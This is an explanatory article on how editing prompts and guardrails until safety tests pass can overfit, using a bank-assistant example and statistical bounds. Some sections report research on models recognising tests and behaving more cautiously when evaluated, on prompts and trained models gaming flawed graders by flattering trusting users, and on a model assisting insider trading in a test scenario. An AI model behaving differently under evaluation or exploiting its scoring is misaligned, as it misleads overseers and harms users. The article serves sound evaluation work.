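# Overfitting by developers who edit prompts until safety tests pass

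## What happens when a team edits a prompt until its safety tests pass?

Developer-side overfitting is improvement on safety tests the developers can see that does not carry over to new inputs of the same kind. It can happen when a team builds a product on a large language model. When some safety tests fail, the team edits the instructions or filters around the model, but not the model itself, and reruns the same tests until they all pass. The edited instructions and filters may fit those tests but leave much of the hazard in place.

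Many of these teams use the model over the internet and cannot change its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. They can write a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation with the model. Companies that own the weights sometimes edit the prompt too, because retraining is slow. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts how its model GPT-5.5 picked up a habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Training had begun before the company found the cause, so staff added an instruction against it to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent. The habit was a harmless quirk of style, but a team can patch a safety failure in the same way.

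A team can also edit a guardrail, which is a rule, filter or prompted judge model that blocks or alters inputs or outputs. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists content filters, block lists and explicit policy checks as typical parts of the guardrail layer.

The team tests the prompt and guardrails with a safety test suite, a fixed set of inputs with a rule for deciding whether each response is acceptable. Zhou's example is an assistant in clinical research software that may answer only questions about the product. The test inputs are requests for diagnoses and treatment recommendations, and a response passes if the assistant refuses, redirects the user safely or offers an alternative within policy.

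*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude developer Anthropic, compares three ways to grade responses. Code that looks for particular words is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can reject valid answers that are worded unexpectedly. A second language model with a written rubric handles free-form text better, but its verdicts vary from run to run and people need to check them against their own judgement. Human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive. The choice matters because a team can fit its edits to the grader as well as to the inputs. If the check searches for a disclaimer, a prompt that tells the model to start every reply with one will pass, whatever advice follows.

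### The edit-test loop

Suppose a bank puts an assistant on its website. The assistant may explain what an index fund is or list the bank's savings rates, but it must not give personal investment advice (a recommendation fitted to one customer's circumstances). The team writes 200 test prompts that try to draw out such advice. On the first run, the assistant gives advice in response to 10 of them, so its observed failure rate, the share of prompts in the test suite that it fails, is 5%.

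The team reads the ten failures. In one, a customer of 62 with £40,000 in savings asks whether to move the money into the bank's technology fund before retiring, and the assistant recommends moving half. Here are two possible additions to the system prompt:

- **A broad rule:** "Never recommend that a customer buy, sell, keep or move an investment, however the question is put. Explain the general considerations and offer an appointment with an adviser."
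- **A case patch:** "If a customer close to retirement asks about the technology fund, do not answer. Offer an appointment with an adviser."

A case patch is an edit that fixes a particular failing test and little else. Either addition could make this test pass. But the case patch changes nothing for a customer of 35 who asks about a bond fund, or for a customer who asks for a short story in which a wise banker advises a man of 62. The broad rule is more likely to work in these cases, although a model may not follow a general instruction in every setting.

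Real instructions can combine a general rule with a list of specific cases. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* described the Codex instruction as a no-creatures policy and reported that it forbade goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons by name. OpenAI's investigators had identified the same words as verbal tics.

A broad rule can also cause over-blocking, which means refusing or filtering requests that should be allowed. The bank's assistant might now decline to say what an index fund is. A suite made up entirely of forbidden requests can't detect this, since every refusal counts as a pass. Anthropic warns against such one-sided tests. When its staff tuned web search in Claude, they wrote some queries that called for a search and others that the model should answer from what it already knew. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to both prompts and tests.

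The bank's team adds some rules and reruns the 200 prompts. Six fail, including one that had passed before. After the team adds more rules, three fail, and after another round, none do. In this edit-test loop, the team runs the suite, reads the failures, edits the prompt or guardrail, and runs the suite again.

Editing a prompt until its tests pass is acceptable practice. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tests drawn from real failures, and to keep a regression suite, a set of tests covering old failures and established tasks that should keep passing nearly every time. Zhou proposes rerunning a frozen regression suite at every change to the prompt templates. If all the tests pass, the team has good reason to think that the known failures have not come back. But the team would be wrong to treat zero failures out of 200 as an estimate of how often the assistant will fail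 with customers.

### Why the pass rate stops being an estimate

In statistics and machine learning, overfitting means fitting the data at hand so closely that the result does worse on new data. The bank wants to know the true failure rate, which is the share of failures over all the inputs the suite is supposed to represent. Here, those inputs are all the requests for personal investment advice that customers might type. The generalization gap is the true failure rate minus the observed one.

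If the 200 prompts are a representative sample, the first result of 5% was a fair estimate of the true rate. Chance could have made it too high or too low, but there was no reason to expect one more than the other, because the prompts had played no part in shaping the assistant. After the edits, there is reason to expect an error in one direction, because the team chose every new rule for its effect on these 200 prompts.

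Take the true rate at the start to be 5% as well, and imagine that the team wrote ten perfect case patches that changed nothing else. The observed rate drops to zero while the true rate stays at about 5%, so the gap is five percentage points. A more skilful team might have found a broad rule that prevents nine in ten such failures everywhere, and patched the one test that still failed. Its observed rate is also zero, but its true rate is 0.5%. One bank gives forbidden advice ten times as often as the other, and the suite returns the same score for both. (How large the error can get depends on the size of the suite and the number of rounds.)

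Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, describes the same problem in machine learning competitions, where teams submit a series of models and see each one's score on the same hidden data. The score is accurate only while the model is independent of that data. Once a team changes its model in response to a score, the model is no longer independent, and its score can keep rising while real performance does not. Hardt was writing about statistical models, so the argument applies to the bank's prompt only by analogy, but the analogy is close because the reasoning depends on how people choose the next version, not on what they are editing. Hardt also applies the argument to a company that repeatedly checks improvements against an internal benchmark before deploying them.

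A prompt can also pass a safety test by chance. Language models can give different replies to the same input, so a test that draws out bad advice one time in four will still pass a single run three times in four. A team that stops editing after the first clean run will sometimes have passed by luck. Running each test several times makes this less likely. Anthropic calculates that a system that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

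The wider principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure tends to lose its value once people make it their target. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, cites it among the standard criticisms of benchmarks, as a warning against putting statistical measurements under competitive pressure. The law also covers problems other than overfitting. The prompt that opens every reply with a disclaimer would pass the bank's word check on new inputs as easily as on old ones, so the team would need a better grader to expose it, because fresh test prompts would not.

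The usual precaution against overfitting to the inputs is to split the tests into two sets. Developers may read and tune against the cases in the development set. They keep the held-out set from the people and tools that edit the prompt, and use it only to judge the result. If the bank had held out 100 of its 200 prompts, it might have found no failures in the development half and four in the held-out half. The better estimate of the failure rate would then have been 4%. If the team then reads those four failures and writes rules for them, the held-out half becomes development data too. NIST, the US standards agency, makes the related point that accuracy on a benchmark's own questions is only one notion of performance, and that common reporting practice conflates it with others.

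Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* describes how staff, working with Claude, repeatedly rewrote the code and descriptions of the tools that a model can call, such as a message search. They left the model's weights alone but still kept held-out tests to make sure that they did not overfit to what they called their "training" evaluations. The post reports improvements on the held-out tests but does not compare them with results on the visible ones. It is direct evidence that experienced developers consider overfitting a real risk when only text and code change, but it does not show how large the risk is.

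### How product teams describe their work

Interviews are the most direct evidence of how teams revise prompts in practice, though the samples are small. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners in various industries for an hour each. Their products included banking chatbots and summaries of call-centre conversations. All five described continually revising their prompts. Early releases worked like long beta tests. When colleagues or users found a case nobody had foreseen, the team typically added a rule to the prompt and quickly checked whether the change generalized. One participant had spent two months only adjusting prompts. Another had considered separate filters but found them too slow, and wrote the guardrails into the system prompt to respond quickly to new attacks.

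The practitioners' test sets were informal, often a list of examples in a shared document. They gave high priority to safety cases, including abusive language and, for some clients, any mention of a competitor. For day-to-day edits, they mostly looked over a handful of outputs and relied on intuition. At one company, three developers spent an hour or two sending the system about 100 queries, and finalized the system prompt if the results looked good. Another participant could arrange a proper human review only about once a month.

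van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, found much the same among 19 practitioners in sectors from healthcare to law. Twelve began with what they called vibe checks, unstructured trials of the system. Eleven were trying to turn such habits into reusable tests, and most had not got as far as they wanted. Seventeen had trouble turning results into improvements, often because they could not tell whether the prompt, the model or some other component had caused a failure. A team in that position may well be tempted by the case patch, which needs no diagnosis, although the interviews did not ask about this.

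Developers do edit and retest prompts in a loop, but doing so with a fixed test suite and a pass rate may be less common than testing more loosely. Developers who invent new queries at each session try new inputs and have less of a fixed target to overfit. However, they also have no failure rate that anyone could later compare with the true one. Neither set of interviews measured how the finished prompts did on unseen inputs.

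### Testing a suite that grows with each fix

Lee and Kahng went on to build a tool for this kind of work, in which the test set grows along with the prompt. In their example, a customer asks a banking chatbot how to manage a credit score while applying for jobs, and the chatbot refuses because it takes the question to be about employment. The developer marks the refusal as wrong and explains that questions about credit scores deserve an answer even when they involve jobs or other life events. The tool generates three similar questions so that the developer can check whether this reason holds beyond the first case. It then proposes a new line for the prompt, adds all the cases to the test set and reruns the whole set, with a judge model giving provisional grades. Having to state a reason and test it on similar cases steers the developer away from a patch that fixes only the original case.

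Sixteen people, recruited through mailing lists for university students in South Korea, tried the tool. Each wrote instructions for moderating comments on a campus forum and a restaurant review site. They used the full tool for one site and a plain version, with the prompt editor and a test set they filled by hand, for the other. Participants had up to ten minutes per task.

The study did test the prompts on unseen inputs. After each task, the participant labelled 20 real posts, 8 of them deliberately borderline, as acceptable or problematic, and Lee and Kahng ran the finished prompt on the same posts. They measured agreement with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed problems and false alarms. It averaged 0.69 with the full tool and 0.56 with the plain one, a difference that chance alone would seldom produce (p = 0.024). Participants made about four revisions with either tool,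 but with the full tool they ended up with larger test sets (averaging 14.2 cases against 7.9) and longer prompts (111 words against 81).

That result is direct evidence of how hand-edited prompts perform on unseen inputs. It does not isolate the effect of the growing test set, because the full tool also suggested reasons and drafted rules. Lee and Kahng also did not measure developer-side overfitting, which would have required comparing each prompt's score on the test set its writer had been working with against its score on the 20 unseen posts. The students edited for ten minutes, far less than the two months that one of Lee and Kahng's interviewees described.

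A simulation in the same paper comes closer to comparing broad rules with case patches. Lee and Kahng replaced the human with fixed if-then policies and measured accuracy on unseen posts, which started at 0.403. One round of revision raised it to 0.428 without the stated reason or the neighbouring cases, and to 0.502 with the full procedure. They concluded that edits based on a reason generalize better than narrow fixes for single cases.

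They also ran the full procedure for eight rounds. Accuracy rose to 0.591 in the seventh round and was 0.588 in the eighth, so repeated editing did not by itself lower accuracy, at least when every round began with newly generated failures and the policy never changed. They don't report an eight-round run of the stripped-down procedure, which would have been closer to what the bank's team does when it patches the same ten failures.

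## How does this differ from training a model on the tests?

A model can also score too high on a test because its training data contained the test, which researchers call contamination. Like developer-side overfitting, contamination can inflate the score on familiar inputs, but the information about the tests is in the model's weights rather than in the prompt.

### Where the information sits

Contamination stores information about the tests in the model's weights. A company trains a model on web text that includes a published benchmark, and training adjusts billions of weights to make the expected answers more likely. It is very hard to find the weights that hold a given test question, and every product built on the model is affected.

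When a team edits a prompt until it passes the tests, the model's weights don't change. Information about the tests enters through the team, and some of it ends up as text in the prompt. The bank's rule about customers close to retirement who ask about the technology fund is there because one test covered exactly that case. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), a critique of benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), treats this as more serious than contamination. Developers can program knowledge of the tests directly into an agent, rather than merely exposing a model to them in training. In principle, a lookup table of answers could score 100% on many agent benchmarks.

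The team also passes on information about the tests by choosing among versions. Suppose it writes eight wordings of the broad rule against recommending investments, runs them all and keeps the one with the fewest failures. The team has used the tests to choose what customers get, even though none of the wordings mentions a test. A choice among eight versions can carry at most three bits of information about the tests (2³ = 8), while a few sentences of case patches can carry far more. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a related measure, which Arora and Zhang proposed in 2021. They estimate overfitting by how much information it would take to describe the model to a referee who knows the field but nothing that could have leaked from the tests. "Never recommend an investment" would add little to that description, since the referee would half expect it, but the clause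 about the technology fund would add a lot.

The bank can undo its edits by restoring the old prompt, although its staff will still remember the tests when they write the next one. Removing contamination from a model that was trained on the tests requires changing its weights.

Contamination may even make a model look worse. In 2024 researchers published a test scenario that pressures a model to trade shares on inside information. Others later wrote 200 versions with the same meaning but different lengths, and ran each one 100 times on several models. Llama 3.3 assisted with the insider trading in more than 85% of runs with the published wording, but in about 1% with much shorter versions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. One explanation is that the scenario had circulated widely and entered Llama's training data. However, nobody checked that data, and the published scenario included a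 marker string meant to keep it out. Llama also assisted at high rates with versions about as long as the original, so length may explain part of the effect. If contamination is the cause, it made failures much more common on the published test than on the short versions. Editing a prompt until the test passes would be unlikely to leave that pattern, because the team would see the failures and keep editing until they disappeared.

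### Five explanations for one gap

Suppose the bank's assistant passes all 200 tests. Staff then read a month of transcripts and find that it gave personal investment advice to 8% of the customers who asked for it. Five things could explain the difference, alone or in combination:

- The team's edits fit the 200 tests and little else (developer-side overfitting).
- The model's training data contained the tests (contamination).
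- The model recognizes a test and behaves more carefully than it does with customers.
- Customers send inputs of another kind, which the suite does not cover.
- The suite measures the wrong thing, for example because its grader passes replies that are unsafe.

Overfitting and contamination can easily occur together, when a team tunes a prompt on a model that has already trained on the tests. Suppose the bank took its 200 prompts from a public benchmark that was in the training data, and that before any edits the assistant failed 9% of new requests but only 5% of the benchmark. If the team then patches the ten benchmark failures and changes nothing else, the gap grows from four percentage points to nine. Contamination accounts for four of those points and the edits for five.

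The two effects are harder to separate if an edit works by triggering responses the model learned from the benchmark during training. A line such as "Reply as you would in a published safety evaluation" might trigger refusals that the model had learned for these 200 prompts, without making its replies to customers any safer. The edit would have raised the score, but only because the benchmark was in the training data. To find that out, the team would have to try the same edit on a model that had not been trained on the benchmark.

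Test recognition is a realistic worry. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. These scores don't measure whether models behave differently when they recognize a test.

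In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 35 models with downloadable weights. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the reply, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Compliance fell with both framings, so these models were not simply behaving better when told they were being assessed.

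A prompt edit could trigger test recognition. If the bank's team adds "Some users will try to trick you into giving advice", the model may respond more cautiously to anything that reads like a trick. The staff's test prompts read like tricks, and new ones they wrote would too, but a customer's rambling message about her pension would not. If the suite was supposed to represent customers' messages, this is overfitting through test recognition, and a held-out set by the same writers would miss it. But the effect of such a line is hard to predict. When Nayan and colleagues put a cue about being tested into the system prompt, 21 of 35 models became worse at telling tests from real use and 14 became better.

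Whether a failure on new inputs counts as overfitting depends on what the test suite is meant to represent. *AI Agents That Matter* discusses STeP, an agent that led the leaderboard of WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of real websites, with a success rate of 35.8%. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the tasks. For example, to open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, the agent added "/user/" and the name to the web address. That should also work for new users on the same copy, but it would break if the site changed its address format. The procedure therefore generalizes if WebArena represents tasks on these sites as they are, but it is overfit if WebArena represents the web at large. STeP's developers wanted to solve fixed tasks known in advance, so the design was reasonable for their purpose, but the score is misleading for anyone choosing a general web agent.

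Published results often don't distinguish this kind of overfitting from training on the tests. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), one guardrail model's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones. But the public prompts were openly harmful and the new ones hid the harm in context, so overfitting, contamination or the harder kind of prompt could explain the drop.

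In test theory, a score lacks construct validity when it does not track the quality it is supposed to measure. According to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), a benchmark can therefore measure a tendency to decline harmful requests only if models have a single such trait. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed safety benchmarks and found that 68% used only isolated, single-turn exchanges. A bank that relied on such a suite would not learn whether a customer could wear its assistant down over ten messages.

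The grader can also be at fault. When Nayan and colleagues also graded their replies by keyword, the effect of calling the situation real shrank from 5.8 percentage points to 0.6. A bad grader does not always lead to overfitting, since the prompt that makes every reply open with a disclaimer passes new tests too. But if each test requires different words, such as "appointment" for one and "risk" for another, and the team adds them to the prompt case by case, the team overfits to the bad grader and the prompt will fail new tests that require other words.

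### How Goodhart's law applies

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a measure can break its link with the goal. The simplest is called regressional. If the measure M equals the goal G plus random noise, anyone who chooses the option with the highest M is selecting partly for noise, and should expect G to be lower than M. The bank does this when it keeps the highest-scoring of eight wordings. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

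In the causal variant, someone acts on the measure without affecting the goal. Their example is a teacher who changes the students' grades, and a case patch changes a test result in much the same way. Most developer-side overfitting falls under these two variants.

In the extremal variant, a measure that tracks the goal over the ordinary range stops tracking it at the extremes. Among moderately cautious prompts, fewer test failures may well mean a better assistant, but a prompt can also reach zero failures by making the model refuse everything. In the adversarial variant, other people exploit the measure for their own goals, as a contractor might if the bank paid by the pass rate.

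### An experiment to tell the causes apart

The bank can separate most of the five causes by changing only the prompt. It keeps the weights, the settings and the grader fixed, and runs the first prompt and the final prompt on four sets of cases:

1. the 200 visible tests;
2. paraphrases of those tests;
3. fresh cases from the same source, by the same writers working to the same brief;
4. cases from another source, such as real customers' messages.

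Call the failure rates on the visible tests O₀ with the first prompt and O₁ with the final one, and the rates on the fresh cases F₀ and F₁. The gap was F₀ − O₀ before the edits and is F₁ − O₁ after them. It has grown by

(F₁ − O₁) − (F₀ − O₀) = (O₀ − O₁) − (F₀ − F₁),

which is the improvement on the visible tests minus the improvement on the fresh cases.

Suppose editing the prompt cut failures from 5% to 0% on the visible tests and from 9% to 8% on the fresh cases. The gap between the two sets was four points before the first edit, because of contamination or because the fresh cases happened to be harder. The edits added another four points because they improved the visible score by five points and the fresh score by only one. A team that tested only the final prompt might attribute the whole eight-point gap to the edits. Testing the original prompt too lets the team subtract anything that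 affects both prompts equally.

| Cause | With the first prompt | Change with the final prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No problem: the edits generalize | Similar failure rates on all four sets | Similar improvement on all four |
| Developer-side overfitting | Similar rates on visible and fresh cases | Large improvement on visible tests, some on paraphrases, little on the rest |
| Contamination | Fewer failures on visible tests than on fresh cases | Similar improvement on both |
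| Test recognition | Few failures on the three sets that look like tests, more on customers' messages | The difference remains |
| Inputs of another kind | Few failures on the first three sets, more on the other source | The difference remains, and may grow |
| Wrong measure | Good scores, but experts disagree with the grader | Scores improve everywhere, and experts see less improvement |

A model that recognizes tests fails in nearly the same pattern as one whose customers send different kinds of requests from those in the tests. The bank could distinguish the two causes by rewriting customers' messages in the style of its tests, and the tests in the style of customers' messages, while keeping each request the same. If the failures follow the style, the model is probably reacting to whether a message looks like a test. Experts have to regrade a sample of replies from both prompts to detect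 whether the measure itself is wrong.

Paraphrases alone are too easy a check, because a patch about the technology fund still applies when a customer asks about the same fund in other words. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found a similar weakness when they analysed models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Models trained on the original wording scored 18.7 percentage points higher on it than on paraphrases, after a correction. This check did not detect models trained on the paraphrases, but those models scored 33.4 points higher on the paraphrases than on newly written questions.

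On HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the best ending for a passage, even clean models scored about 21 points higher on the original wording, because paraphrasing had made the questions harder. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted a clean model's gap from each suspect model's gap. The bank's experiment makes a similar correction, with the first prompt in place of the clean model. Xiao and Cheng's method supports this design only by analogy, since their models differed in their weights and not in their prompts. *ConStat* (2024) is a precedent for using several comparison sets. It distinguishes contamination tied to a test's wording, to its particular questions and to the benchmark as a whole.

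A drop on new data is weak evidence of overfitting by itself. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, found that one contamination detector gave false alarms when the comparison data came from a different distribution. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* recounts that when researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, accuracy fell, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over to the new ones. Comparing improvements on visible and held-out cases can also be evidence that a prompt is not overfitted. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), automated tuning raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and by 10.5 on 19 held-out ones, although the held-out improvement amounts to only two cases.

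*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on reworded factual and mathematical questions. Rewording changed up to 23% of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, while average accuracy usually moved by no more than five points. If a test passes in its original wording and fails in a paraphrase, the cause may therefore be ordinary instability rather than overfitting, so the bank should compare averages over many cases.

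The experiment also needs a first prompt written before anyone had seen the tests. If its author had already read them, both versions contain the leak and the comparison will miss it. The comparison can also mislead when the suite consists of past failures. The first prompt might fail 80% of those tests and 5% of ordinary fresh cases. A good broad rule that prevents nine in ten failures everywhere would then improve the test score by 72 points and the fresh score by 4.5, and that gap would look like severe overfitting. When the starting rates differ this much, the team should compare the proportion of failures removed, which here is 90% in both sets.

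### Can a reader spot overfitting in the prompt?

In *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful*, Silver (2026) argues that reading the prompt often does not work, though it would take less work than running an experiment. Silver wrote two prompts that ask GPT-4.1 to solve planning problems in a formal language. One tells the model that it is an AI planner, asks for step-by-step reasoning and gives an example of the output format. The other asks it to imagine narrating a story in which the actions unfold. Readers have to guess which prompt did better. Silver had reworded the story prompt until the model solved 80% of ten tasks, and had reworded the planner prompt to lower its score until the model solved 30%.

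Neither prompt contains anything from the ten tasks, so a reader has no leaked detail to find. Silver does not report results on other tasks, so the story prompt may be better in general, or it may have done well on these ten by chance. We therefore don't know how much Silver overfitted, but the example supports the argument about reading, because a reader can't tell from the wording which explanation is right. Silver accepts that a reader can sometimes spot very specific phrasing that should not be there.

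Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, are more hopeful. They set up three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. In one, simulated users described mistaken or speculative beliefs, and the model scored higher for agreeing with users who trusted AI advice uncritically. Biddulph and Carroll trained some models to score higher through reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. For others, they left the weights unchanged and used GEPA, a method in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the system prompt based on the scores.

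One of GEPA's prompts explicitly told the model to check how the user had treated advice in the past, then confirm a trusting user's suspicions and debunk a sceptical user's. The trained models very rarely mentioned in their written reasoning that they were sorting users this way. Across all three tasks, prompts that led to frequent exploitation usually described it, and more reliably than the reasoning of models trained to exploit at similar rates. When Biddulph and Carroll had a model delete the instructions to exploit, exploitation generally fell and performance on the real goal improved.

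The comparison somewhat favours the prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks in which a model can exploit the scoring without reasoning about it. Deletion was also incomplete. An instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" still tended to make the model endorse users' delusions, even though the instruction never mentioned this. If a model already exploits a flaw without any instruction, the prompt doesn't have to mention it. More importantly for the bank, these were general tricks for beating a flawed measure rather than patches for particular tests. They bear on developer-side overfitting by analogy, because a patch that applies only to the technology fund has to identify the fund somehow, and a reader can usually see that.

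A reader who checks prompts for signs of gaming will also raise false alarms. In *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026), a model judge looked for prompts that gamed their criteria, for instance by turning a request for "at least 50" sentences into "exactly 65". It flagged 86% of the prompts from one automated optimizer and 37% from another, but also 12.8% of the original prompts, which no optimizer had edited.

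Reading the prompt therefore works fairly well for finding case patches but poorly for finding a wording that scored well by luck. For lucky wordings, a footnote in Silver's post includes Nishanth Kumar's suggestion to have a language model paraphrase the prompt and to report both versions' scores. If the bank's final prompt loses most of its improvement when reworded, the improvement depended on the exact words. That would be grounds for suspicion but not proof of overfitting, since a particular wording can also work better on new inputs.

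## How far can a passing test suite mislead?

Probability theory can quantify how far a clean run can mislead if the bank's 200 prompts are a random sample of customers' real requests for investment advice. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) sets the same condition for safety-critical software: each test case must appear in testing as often as it does in real operation. Prompts that staff invent don't meet this condition. The results below are derived mathematically rather than from observing teams at work.

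### Choosing the luckiest of many prompts

If the assistant's true failure rate is 5%, it fails 10 of 200 random prompts on average, and between 4 and 16 about 97% of the time.

Now suppose the team writes 50 versions of the system prompt, each with a true failure rate of 5% and independent results. The team runs them all and keeps the one with the fewest failures. Any single version has a 2.6% chance of failing four or fewer test prompts, but there is a 74% chance that at least one of the 50 does. On average the best version fails 3.8 test prompts, so the team would report a failure rate of about 2% when customers would experience 5%.

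A team seldom reaches zero failures just by picking a lucky wording. A version with a true failure rate of 5% passes all 200 test prompts with probability 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500, so the team would need nearly 20,000 independent versions for an even chance of one clean run. If a team gets from ten failures to none in a few rounds, it has done something other than pick a lucky wording. Luck can more easily remove the last few failures. At a true failure rate of 1%, a version passes every prompt 13% of the time, and five independent versions are enough for an even chance of a clean run.

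Assuming that the versions fail independently also exaggerates the effect. The bank's 50 versions run on the same model and share most of their text, so they will tend to fail the same prompts. If they all failed the same ones, their scores would be equal, and choosing among them would add no error. Between these extremes, the expected drop in failures is roughly proportional to √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two versions' failure counts. With a correlation of 0.75, the best of 50 would show about seven failures instead of four.

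*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this similarity in 66 models built for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. By accounting for the similarity, Mania and colleagues could guarantee equally accurate test scores for about four times as many models.

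That evidence applies to prompts only by analogy, and the bank should not copy its measure. Two unrelated versions that each fail 5% of prompts agree on 90.5% of them, because both pass nearly everything. The overlap between their failures is more informative. If two independent versions each fail ten of 200 prompts, they share half a failure on average. If they share eight, chance is a much less likely explanation.

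### Rerunning a test until it passes

A single prompt can also pass by chance, since a model's replies vary from run to run. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models, 20 times each. The runs used different random seeds and four settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs.

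Even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness, 5% to 12% of requests got different labels in five runs, probably because of rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and requests about self-harm the most stable. Larsen did not test edited system prompts, but the study is direct evidence that a safety verdict can flip when nobody has changed anything.

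Suppose 20 of the bank's 200 prompts fail half the time and the other 180 never fail. The failure rate on the suite is 5%, and a first run shows about ten failures. Staff rerun only the failed tests and cross off each one that passes. About five are left after one rerun and two or three after the next. After six reruns, there is an 85% chance that every prompt has passed at least once, even though the assistant is as unsafe as before. If staff had edited the system prompt before each rerun, they would probably have credited the edits with the improvement.

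Rerunning the whole suite each time makes this much less likely, because all 20 unstable prompts would have to pass in the same run, which happens about once in a million runs. Reruns also can't produce a passing result if the same ten prompts fail every time. How far reruns can mislead therefore depends on how many of the failures are intermittent, and the team can find that out only by repeating the tests that passed as well as the ones that failed.

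A fair estimate counts every run, not just the latest. Larsen recommends one run per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones, to match the majority verdict over many runs. A majority verdict is too lenient for the bank, because a prompt that draws out forbidden advice 40% of the time would usually count as a pass. Averaging all runs would record it as 0.4 of a failure.

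The same arithmetic gives the number of clean runs a team needs before it calls an intermittent failure fixed. The book *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) works this out for intermittent software bugs. If a fix did nothing, a test that used to fail with probability f would still pass n times in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Getting that below 1% takes seven clean runs for a test that failed half the time and 44 for one that failed a tenth of the time. More runs don't replace more prompts, though, because ten runs of 200 prompts still cover only 200 requests.

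### How much each round of results gives away

In the cases so far, the test results did not affect what the team wrote next. In an edit-test loop they do, and the usual way to account for this is to count the versions the team could have ended up with.

The calculation starts with one version that somebody wrote before seeing any tests. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, the chance that its true failure rate exceeds the observed rate by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of tests. With M such versions, the chance that at least one has an error that large is at most M times as big. (Statisticians call this step the union bound.) Setting M·e^(−2nε²) equal to δ, the risk of error that the team accepts, and solving for ε gives

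ε = √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

With 200 prompts and a 5% risk, ε is 8.7 percentage points for one version and 13 for 50 versions fixed in advance.

Once the team reacts to results, 50 is too small a value for M. The team tested 50 versions, but a different sample of prompts would have given different results and led it to write different versions, and M has to include those too. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) limits the number of possibilities by the amount of feedback. If everything an analyst has learned from the data fits into k bits, the analyst has at most 2ᵏ possible next steps. A pass or fail is one bit, so 50 rounds can lead to 2⁵⁰ different versions, about a quadrillion. A failure count on 200 prompts can take 201 values, so 50 counts can lead to 201⁵⁰ versions.

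| What the team learns from the 200 prompts | M | Largest gap, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing before it has written its only version | 1 | 8.7 points |
| Nothing before it has written all 50 versions | 50 | 13 points |
| One bit per round, for 50 rounds | 2⁵⁰ | 31 points |
| The failure count each round, for 50 rounds | 201⁵⁰ | 82 points |

The last figure is nearly useless, because a bank with no failures shows only that the true failure rate is below 82%.

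The bound is much tighter than in the third row for a team that sees only a pass or a fail and retires the suite at the first pass. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) points out that every result before that pass is a fail. Each round therefore has only one possible history, so M is 50 again and the bound returns to 13 points.

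Larger suites also help, but slowly, because halving the error bound ε takes four times as many tests. Renggli and colleagues calculate that 32 rounds of pass-or-fail feedback need 6,279 labelled examples for an error of at most five percentage points at 99.99% confidence, and about 157,000 for one point. They thought 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical for many of their users, assuming two seconds per label, but deciding whether a reply amounts to personal investment advice takes longer.

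All these calculations suppose that the developers know nothing about the tests except the feedback. The bank's staff read the failures. If ten prompts fail, there are about 22 quadrillion possible sets of ten, so a bare list of which ones failed can carry 54 bits, more than 50 rounds of passes and fails. Staff also see the full text of each prompt and reply, and can copy details into case patches. Whatever 200 prompts they had been given, they could have written patches to fit them, so this way of counting no longer gives a useful M. (Bounds based on the length or probability of the final prompt may still apply, and some testing mechanisms keep M small by limiting the feedback.)

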